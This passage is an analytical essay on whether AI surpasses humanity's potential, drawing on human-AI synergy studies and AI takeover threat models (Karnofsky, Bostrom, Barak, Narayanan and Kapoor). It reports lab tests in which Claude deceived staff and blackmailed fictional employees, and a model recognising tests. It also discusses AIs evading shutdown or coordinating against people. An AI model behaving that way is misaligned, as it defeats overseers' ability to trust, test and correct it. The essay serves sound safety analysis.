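Tax experts who compete with a group of AI agents would probably use AI themselves. Suppose the experts could score 90 at their best without AI and 97 with it. An AI that scores 95 alone has exceeded their potential without AI, but not their potential with it. Their potential with AI will also rise as the models they can use improve. At the extreme, humanity could pass any test by building an AI that passes it.

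### Three ways to fix the benchmark

The simplest solution is to exclude advanced AI from the human side. This is the natural way to read Ngo's benchmark of a globally coordinated humanity, since AI would otherwise be compared partly with itself. His later definition, in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, specifies how many people there are and how much time they have, but not which tools they can use.

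It is hard to decide which AI is "advanced" enough to ban when measuring what humanity can do. Search engines and spam filters use machine learning, and phones can run chess programs that beat any human player. Banning all of these would take away tools people have used for years, but if only the AI under test were banned, people could use last month's model, which may be almost as good.

Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only the technology of 2010. That was two years before AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the current boom in neural networks, so the cutoff excludes nearly all of today's AI without requiring a definition of "advanced". It also keeps the benchmark fixed, so an AI that passes it in 2027 will still have passed it in 2040. But the benchmark will become less informative about the people alive at the time. A hospital deciding in 2040 whether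 to keep its radiologists will want to know what they add to its software, which their performance with 2010 technology won't show.

The third approach asks directly whether people still add anything. Under the "human obsolescence" definition that Genewein and colleagues considered, an AI is superintelligent if it performs virtually identically alone and together with a large group of people. Let $A(x)$ be the AI's score alone on task $x$, and $T(x)$ the best score that people and the AI could achieve together. People are obsolete at the task when:

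$$T(x) - A(x) \approx 0$$

This standard, $T(x)$, is at least as demanding as humanity's potential performance without AI, $M(x)$, because people who have an AI can always ignore it. An AI that matches $T(x)$ must therefore roughly match or exceed $M(x)$, but an AI can exceed $M(x)$ without matching $T(x)$. In the tax example, the AI scores 95, which is 5 points above the experts' potential without AI, but the experts could still raise that score to 97.

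Genewein and colleagues gave two reasons for not adopting this definition. First, it could set a much higher bar than their own definition does if people can use AI to extend their abilities far into the superhuman range. An AI could outperform every laboratory on Earth and still not qualify, because the laboratories could improve its results a little.

Second, they think the definition encourages a common oversight, which is to forget that even if people could no longer contribute any thinking, they would still be needed to get results from the AI that people find worthwhile. An AI might design houses better than any architect, but a family would still have to tell it how they want to live. This is a good reason to avoid the word "obsolete", but it is a weaker objection to the measurement, because researchers can include the family's wishes in the task and then test whether an architect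 improves the AI's design.

It can also be hard to measure AI separately from the people who use it. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) points out that some measures of AI tacitly include the user, who picks suitable tasks, corrects the output and solves parts of the problem. Similarly, Alpöge steered Claude towards the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Do people still add anything?

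Researchers distinguish between "augmentation", in which people do better with AI than without it, and "synergy", in which people and AI together do better than either does alone. When the AI is stronger than the people, only synergy shows that the people add anything.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations, where a gain of 0.5 would lift an average performer above about 69% of the others. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, which is called augmentation. But they did 0.23 worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, so there was no synergy on average.

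The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people were better alone, the combination beat them by 0.46. When the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

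People judging the reviews would have done better if they had always copied the AI's answer. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues studied. The researchers suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it.

If so, people's contributions should shrink as AI improves. This seems to have happened in chess, where Kasparov promoted a form of the game played by teams of people and programs, later called "centaurs". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes from this that human help can be valuable while programs are imperfect, but can become neutral or even harmful as the programs get stronger. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) cautions against treating centaur chess as simply a success or a failure, because tournament evidence suggests that programs replaced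 some human skills and complemented others.

The newest evidence, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, such as chatbots. It used AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The 0.35 gap comes from only 54 experiments, and falls to 0.20 without the outliers. It doesn't show that combinations of people and AI have got worse since 2024, because the margins of error overlap. The review also included only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the experiments probably used models well behind today's.

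These studies measure how well people and AI worked together in practice. They could always have submitted the answers of whichever was better, the people or the AI, so the shortfall is a process loss, meaning a loss caused by how they worked together. It doesn't establish that people have nothing to add. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments could explain this.

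People may also need more practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people did about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. With feedback, people and AI together did 0.12 better than the better of the two alone, and without it 0.17 worse, though neither figure was reliably different from zero.

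The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice. Combinations with explanations did 0.30 better if people got feedback and 0.31 worse if they didn't. This makes sense because a plausible explanation can mislead someone who never finds out that the advice was wrong. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else may have caused the difference.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports clearer evidence of synergy. The study analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o alone 71%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, to roughly 80%.

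Even Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model that scored only 39% alone, raised people's accuracy by 16 points, to about 72%. If people and Llama made independent mistakes, at least one of them would be right on about 73% of the questions. The true share is probably lower, since hard questions tend to be hard for both. So people did about as well as if they had chosen perfectly between their own answer and Llama's, which suggests that the conversation itself helped them. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

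Conversation seems to matter, because Riedl and Weidmann found the opposite in an older dataset where people couldn't reply to the AI's advice. On every question the AI got wrong, people did worse with its advice than without it.

They also found that the people who did best alone were not always the ones who did best with AI. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew benefited more from using it, but were no better at solving problems alone. So even the best-individual benchmark can change when people use AI, because a different person may come first.

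GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's best models would leave people much less room to improve on the AI's answers to multiple-choice questions. The study shows that people can improve on the answers of an AI that outperforms them, but it doesn't show that they still do so with the AI of late 2026.

### Does AI bring people closer to their potential?

AI might also help people work better together, by collecting facts that nobody would have mentioned or finding agreements that nobody would have proposed. Whether this narrows the gap between a group's realised and potential performance depends partly on whether the AI counts as one of the group's tools. If it does, it raises both. For example, if a committee scores 50 but could score 70, and AI raises these figures to 60 and 90, the committee does better but the gap grows from 20 points to 30.

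The best-known experiments of this kind used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that looks for common ground between people who disagree. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

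In groups of about five, each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined these predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which statements to show the group. The members then ranked the statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to revise it. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

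To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues randomly chose one person in each of 75 groups to act as mediator. These mediators were trained and promised a bonus for statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators, but the machine took only seconds to produce a statement, compared with several minutes for the human mediators.

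The process also left groups less divided. The majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not increase in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. But views also converged when a human mediator's statement had won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator rather than from AI.

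The machine's statements reflected the minority view as well as the majority's. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view, and that view had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms.

Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. They found some evidence that opinions moved in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. For example, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change.

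These results are about agreement, and a group can agree on a bad decision. The committee that appointed Anna unanimously chose the weaker candidate. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues accept that it may write an ill-informed statement if the opinions it receives are ill-informed. A mediator that hears from each person privately could in principle uncover facts that only one member knows, as in a hidden profile, but the experiments didn't test this.

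Most of the later criticism concerns the purpose of deliberation. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe questions the nature of the agreement the machine produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), he argues that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for good discussion rather than its goal. *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025) reports that Habermas said the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion.

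*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) objects that the system gives people a secondary role. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) adds that treating democracy as a technical problem takes the politics out of it.

These are mainly reasons to doubt that the machine's statements deserve political authority. Whether the machine makes groups more capable is a different question, but the two overlap if people learn to trust one another by talking. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who use their method may miss the chance to build relationships, and nations may need that trust to keep an agreement for decades.

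It is also unclear how far the method can scale. At most five people in each group gave opinions, though Tessler and colleagues note that newer models could read a thousand opinions at once. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), discusses whether AI could ease the conflict between including everyone, treating them equally and having them think carefully about an issue.

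*Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator but not the participants, who still have to read and write. If all eight billion people spent 15 minutes on one question, it would take two billion hours, or about a million working years. The paper explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That could save most of this time, but the more the representatives decide for themselves, the harder it is to count the result as humanity's own performance.

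### Better ideas, but more alike

AI can improve each person's work while making a group's ideas less varied. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Judges rated stories about 8% more novel when the writers could request up to five ideas, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI were more similar to one another than those written without it.

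In 2025, Niklas Holzner, Sebastian Maier and Stefan Feuerriegel pooled 28 studies of AI and creativity and found the same pattern. People who used AI did 0.27 standard deviations better on creative tasks than people who didn't, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse.

This matters most when a group needs only one excellent idea. Suppose 1,000 people each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of thinking of a cure. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 63%. If AI doubles each person's chance and their ideas stay independent, the group's chance rises to 86%. But if AI also steers people towards the same few approaches, so that the 1,000 people produce only 200 independent ideas, the group's chance falls to 33%, about half what it was without AI, even though each person's chance has doubled.

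In this example, AI would help overall as long as people kept more than 500 independent ideas. The experiments can't show whether they would, because a similarity score doesn't measure how many independent ideas a group has. Also, everyone in the story experiment used the same model for much the same assignment, whereas researchers bring different problems and data to a model. Using several models might help, though probably less than one would hope, because Jiang and colleagues found that different models gave similar responses.

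### Is AI part of humanity's intelligence?

In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models are better understood as a way for people to use what other people know than as humanity's rivals. They compare them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. The price of copper, for example, condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know, and a builder can act on it without meeting any of them. A language model similarly condenses what millions of authors have written. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether AI is smarter than humanity, because a model, like a library, is something people use to learn from each other.

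In a 2026 essay, Evans and colleagues describe language models as "the cultural ratchet made computationally active", the ratchet being the build-up of knowledge over generations. They expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents in constantly changing groups. One person might direct many agents in the morning and share a single AI with many others in the afternoon. If they are right, the most important thing to measure is how well these mixed groups perform.

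This view shows that it is artificial to imagine people without AI. Nobody excludes writing when measuring humanity's capability, and in a few decades it may seem just as odd to exclude language models.

AI and humanity can still be compared. A mathematician also learns from other people's books, yet she can prove a theorem that none of their authors could. The comparison depends on whether a system can take on a task and return a result by itself. Libraries and copper prices can't do this, but Anthropic's model did when it proved that VP ≠ VNP. Researchers can give such a system the same problem as the people whose writing trained it and compare the results.

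Defenders of the cultural view could reply that people built the model, chose the problem and paid for the computers. But universities also train mathematicians, suggest problems to them and pay their salaries, and people still compare one mathematician's work with another's. The cultural view seems most accurate when somebody uses a model to look up or summarise what others have written, and least accurate when an agent works alone for days on an unsolved problem.

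Many cases fall in between. For these, one can measure each side's contribution by removing that side. In the bird experiment, removing either the people or the AI lowered accuracy, but with the fake hotel reviews, removing the people raised it.

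## Would an AI have to surpass humanity's potential to overpower it?

An AI doesn't gain control over people by being better than them at a task. The model that proved VP ≠ VNP gained no authority over anyone by doing so, and heads of government can command armies without understanding the proof. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and argues that debates about AI's risks should focus on power rather than intelligence. Power depends partly on capability, but also on resources, position (such as whose orders people follow) and how much time there is to act.

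In *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that physicists don't run the world. He thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. If AI follows the same pattern, a large population of AIs is more likely to become powerful than a single brilliant one.

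### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, bases an argument on such a population in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He asks only whether AIs could defeat humanity, not whether they would want to attack it.

He supposes that around 2036 a company trains an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely from a computer. Training it takes about 10³⁰ operations, while running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the company then uses the same amount of computing to run the AI, it gets

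$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

of work, enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves.

The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their number might soon reach billions. If they acted together against people, humanity would face an opponent with similar skills and similar or greater numbers. Karnofsky concludes that such an opponent could defeat everyone. He doesn't think people could rely on switching the computers off, because a large population of AIs would probably find a way to protect itself from this.

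The argument that AI could overpower humanity does not require superintelligence. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky said one could make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that AI will never be smarter than a human.

Numbers alone don't establish Karnofsky's conclusion. India has close to a billion people of working age, more than the initial AI population, and it couldn't defeat the rest of the world combined. For the conclusion to hold, the AIs would also have to multiply quickly or be much more skilled than an average worker. Karnofsky expects both, and suggests that each copy might match a highly paid scientist or engineer. The AIs would also have to share an aim and have access to resources.

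### How the premises have fared

The premise about numbers has gained support since 2022. By the rough estimate given earlier, the world's AI chips could run about 500 million copies of a large model by the end of 2026, ten years before Karnofsky's date. Judging by Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, these copies aren't yet as capable as the workers he imagined.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei asks what would happen if a country of 50 million people appeared, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten mental actions for each of ours. At that speed, they would do about as much thinking as 500 million people. Amodei thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

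Karnofsky assumed that the AIs would share an aim, and the evidence for this is mixed. AISafety.info's *Human-level is not the limit* describes advanced AI as a hive of supergeniuses "moving with perfect coordination", but the agents on Moltbook mostly ignored one another. By 2025 Karnofsky thought that AIs trying to take over might struggle most with coordinating across different companies, as he explains in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He added that people would still be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

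On the other hand, only a few different AIs may need to coordinate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Researchers have also found correlated errors across models, which makes this more worrying. But models that pick the same wrong answer in an exam don't necessarily have the same goals, and even copies with identical values could disagree about what to do.

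There is now more evidence that AIs can act against their developers' wishes. Amodei reports that in laboratory tests Claude deceived Anthropic's staff and blackmailed fictional employees, and that other companies' models often behaved similarly. He still rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce power-seeking AIs. That claim depends on AIs pursuing one narrow goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more psychologically complex. Amodei and Karnofsky have an interest in Anthropic's success, which could bias them towards thinking that AI will be powerful and that a careful company can manage it.

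The last premise is that AIs would have access to resources. Karnofsky expected people to provide most of these, because it would be profitable to use AI throughout the economy. This has begun in software, where Amodei says some of the strongest engineers he has met now give almost all their programming to AI. But a company can let an AI write its code without giving the AI control of its bank account or factories.

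Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will remain careful about this. In their example, a robot told to get paperclips as fast as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. Such a trial would catch a clumsy AI but would be less reliable for one that knew it was being tested. Amodei says Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests. The Knight First Amendment Institute treats deception as an engineering problem and argues that better AI will also make deception easier to detect.

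### Bostrom's superpowers

Nick Bostrom sets a much higher threshold in *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI has one of these superpowers only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation.

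This is an enormous requirement. An AI system that earned $10 trillion a year would produce more than any country except the United States and China. It still wouldn't have the economic superpower, because the rest of the world would produce about ten times as much.

An AI might not need to acquire all six, since if it were good enough at AI research, it could use that skill to develop the others. It also might not need any of them. Carlsmith sets a lower bar in his argument about AI risk. According to *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, he considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. So Bostrom compares AI with everyone else combined, Carlsmith with the best individuals, and Karnofsky with ordinary skilled workers in very large numbers.

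Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, sets out Bostrom's reasoning as a formal argument. He separates the claim that a superintelligence could take control of all of Earth's resources from the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. A critic can therefore reject the first claim without taking a view on what AIs would want.

Bostrom argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their great power over other animals. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that a much larger increase had come before humans and had no such effect. He wrote that a supercomputer's relation to us might be like a man's to a mouse, but that it might also be "like the relation of an elephant to a mouse".

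One of the group's readers objected that even Stone Age humans spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Another attributed most of our power to accumulated knowledge, much as Henrich does. If the second reader is right, Davis's objection is weaker against AI than against a newly evolved animal, because AI starts with much of what we have written down.

### A divided opponent

An AI would have to meet Bostrom's threshold to overpower humanity only if the rest of civilisation acted as one. AISafety.info's *How can an AGI be smarter than all of humanity?* argues that an AI less capable than all of humanity combined might still overpower it, because humanity is not unified. Some people might work for the AI, and others might be too busy opposing one another. Nobody knows how to get all of humanity to collaborate, or can count on finding out before AGI arrives.

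A time limit makes this worse. Suppose governments learn that an AI system has begun to act against them, and that they can still remove it for the next 30 days. If they were organised as well as possible, they could agree on a response and carry it out in five days. As they now work, with rival intelligence agencies and slow negotiations, they would need 90. The AI would therefore win without having surpassed humanity's potential. If it also thought ten times as fast as people, as in Amodei's example, it could do 300 days' worth of thinking in those 30 days.

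Governments might do better than usual in an emergency. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows On Theory, 2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak cites the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that they can mobilise quickly and enforce harsh measures. But the pandemic was an obvious threat. Karnofsky expects some warning signs of an AI takeover, though he compares them to the signs before a revolution, when people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

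Being divided can also protect people. If one organisation ran every power station and every army, an opponent could win by taking control of it. In a May 2026 essay on their site, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that restricting access to AI is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, and that spreading defences across society is more resilient. The best way of organising society for a fast response may therefore not be the best for surviving a surprise.

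### Would people have enough AI on their side?

Barak goes further and argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, meaning one that doesn't follow its developers' intentions. In his view, the damage such an AI can do depends on its power relative to others, not on its absolute power. He gives the example of North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. A country with those weapons might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea today is poor and isolated. He concedes that a superintelligence with no rivals would destroy humanity if that were its goal.

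He simplifies the problem by measuring intelligence in units of computing power. Let $D$ be the amount that defenders use and $A$ the amount that attackers use, and let $d$ and $a$ be how much each side achieves per unit. The defence holds, roughly, as long as:

$$dD > aA$$

If defenders have 50 units and attackers have 5, the attackers can win only if each of their units is more than ten times as effective as a defending unit. Barak accepts that AI may help one side more than the other, but says the advantage isn't infinite. He also thinks the resources an attack requires may grow faster than its size, and that more intelligence might have prevented some past attacks. For instance, Japan's leaders might not have attacked Pearl Harbor if they had foreseen the consequences.

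Amodei gives two reasons why this balance might fail. First, some technologies may favour attackers so strongly that even a few hostile AIs could do enormous damage. Second, AI companies use similar training methods, perhaps on a very small number of underlying models, so their AIs may go wrong together. In the example, if half the defenders' AIs changed sides, the attackers would have 30 units and the defenders 25.

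How much this matters depends on how independent the failures are. Suppose five companies run equal numbers of AIs, and each company's AIs have a 10% chance of being hostile. If the failures are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one company's AIs will be hostile, but less than a 1% chance that a majority of all the AIs will be. If all five companies' AIs share the same flaws, both chances are 10%. Using different models makes people more likely to face a hostile AI but much less likely to face more hostile AIs than friendly ones, which is an improvement by Barak's reasoning.

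In 2022, Karnofsky dismissed the balance-of-power reply, arguing that it doesn't help if AIs collectively have different goals from people and cooperate against them. This contradicts Barak less than it seems to, because Karnofsky assumed that the AIs would unite against people, whereas Barak assumes that most of them would be on our side. Karnofsky largely agrees with Barak about that case. In 2023 he described a good outcome in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones, much as law-abiding people outnumber criminals, and in 2025 he said that having "90% of resources on the side of good" usually wins. They mostly disagree about how likely AIs are to fail together.

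Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help, apart from a few tasks such as chess. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they argue that disaster would take two steps. Capable AI would have to become powerful, and then escape control. People who worry about superintelligence mostly try to prevent the second step by giving AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first, with measures such as audits, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs.

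Their claim is nearly true of humanity's potential with AI, since people can always use the AI's answer, but it is less convincing about what people achieve in practice. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, when the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. People also can't safely rely on an AI's help against other copies of itself.

The 2025 essay excludes military AI, an important omission when judging who would win a conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to adopt AI slowly, but they acknowledged in 2026 that attackers don't have to wait for businesses. Their case for safety therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, adds that a gradual start wouldn't make AI continuous with past technologies, because its effects may be gradual only at first.

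### Matching the benchmark to the question

An AI could overpower humanity while falling far short of humanity's potential, because in a conflict it would have to beat only what people actually managed to do in the time available. They would fight with the institutions, alliances and trustworthy AI tools they had then.

Exceeding humanity's potential wouldn't be enough for an AI to overpower humanity either. An AI might be able to prove theorems no human organisation would ever find, yet have very little power because it ran on one closely guarded computer and controlled nothing else. Its abilities would matter in a conflict only if they helped it gain resources or a better position.

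Actual performance is also the right benchmark for economic competition. Dwarkesh expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the normal capitalist way, without any one AI outthinking the world. Such a firm only has to make a better or cheaper product than its existing rivals do, even if those rivals could do better by pooling all their knowledge.

Humanity's potential performance is the right benchmark for asking what AI could discover that people never would. If an AI finds a cure that today's laboratories have missed, patients benefit even if better-organised laboratories could have found it. But in that case governments could also get more such cures by reorganising research, while only AI could provide cures that are beyond humanity's potential to find.

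Anyone preparing for a conflict needs both benchmarks. In the example of the 30-day deadline, the governments needed 90 days to respond but could have done it in five if perfectly organised, so practising a joint response beforehand might have saved them. If they had needed 40 days even when perfectly organised, practice would not have been enough. They would have needed better tools or an earlier warning, or they would have had to keep the AI from gaining so much power.
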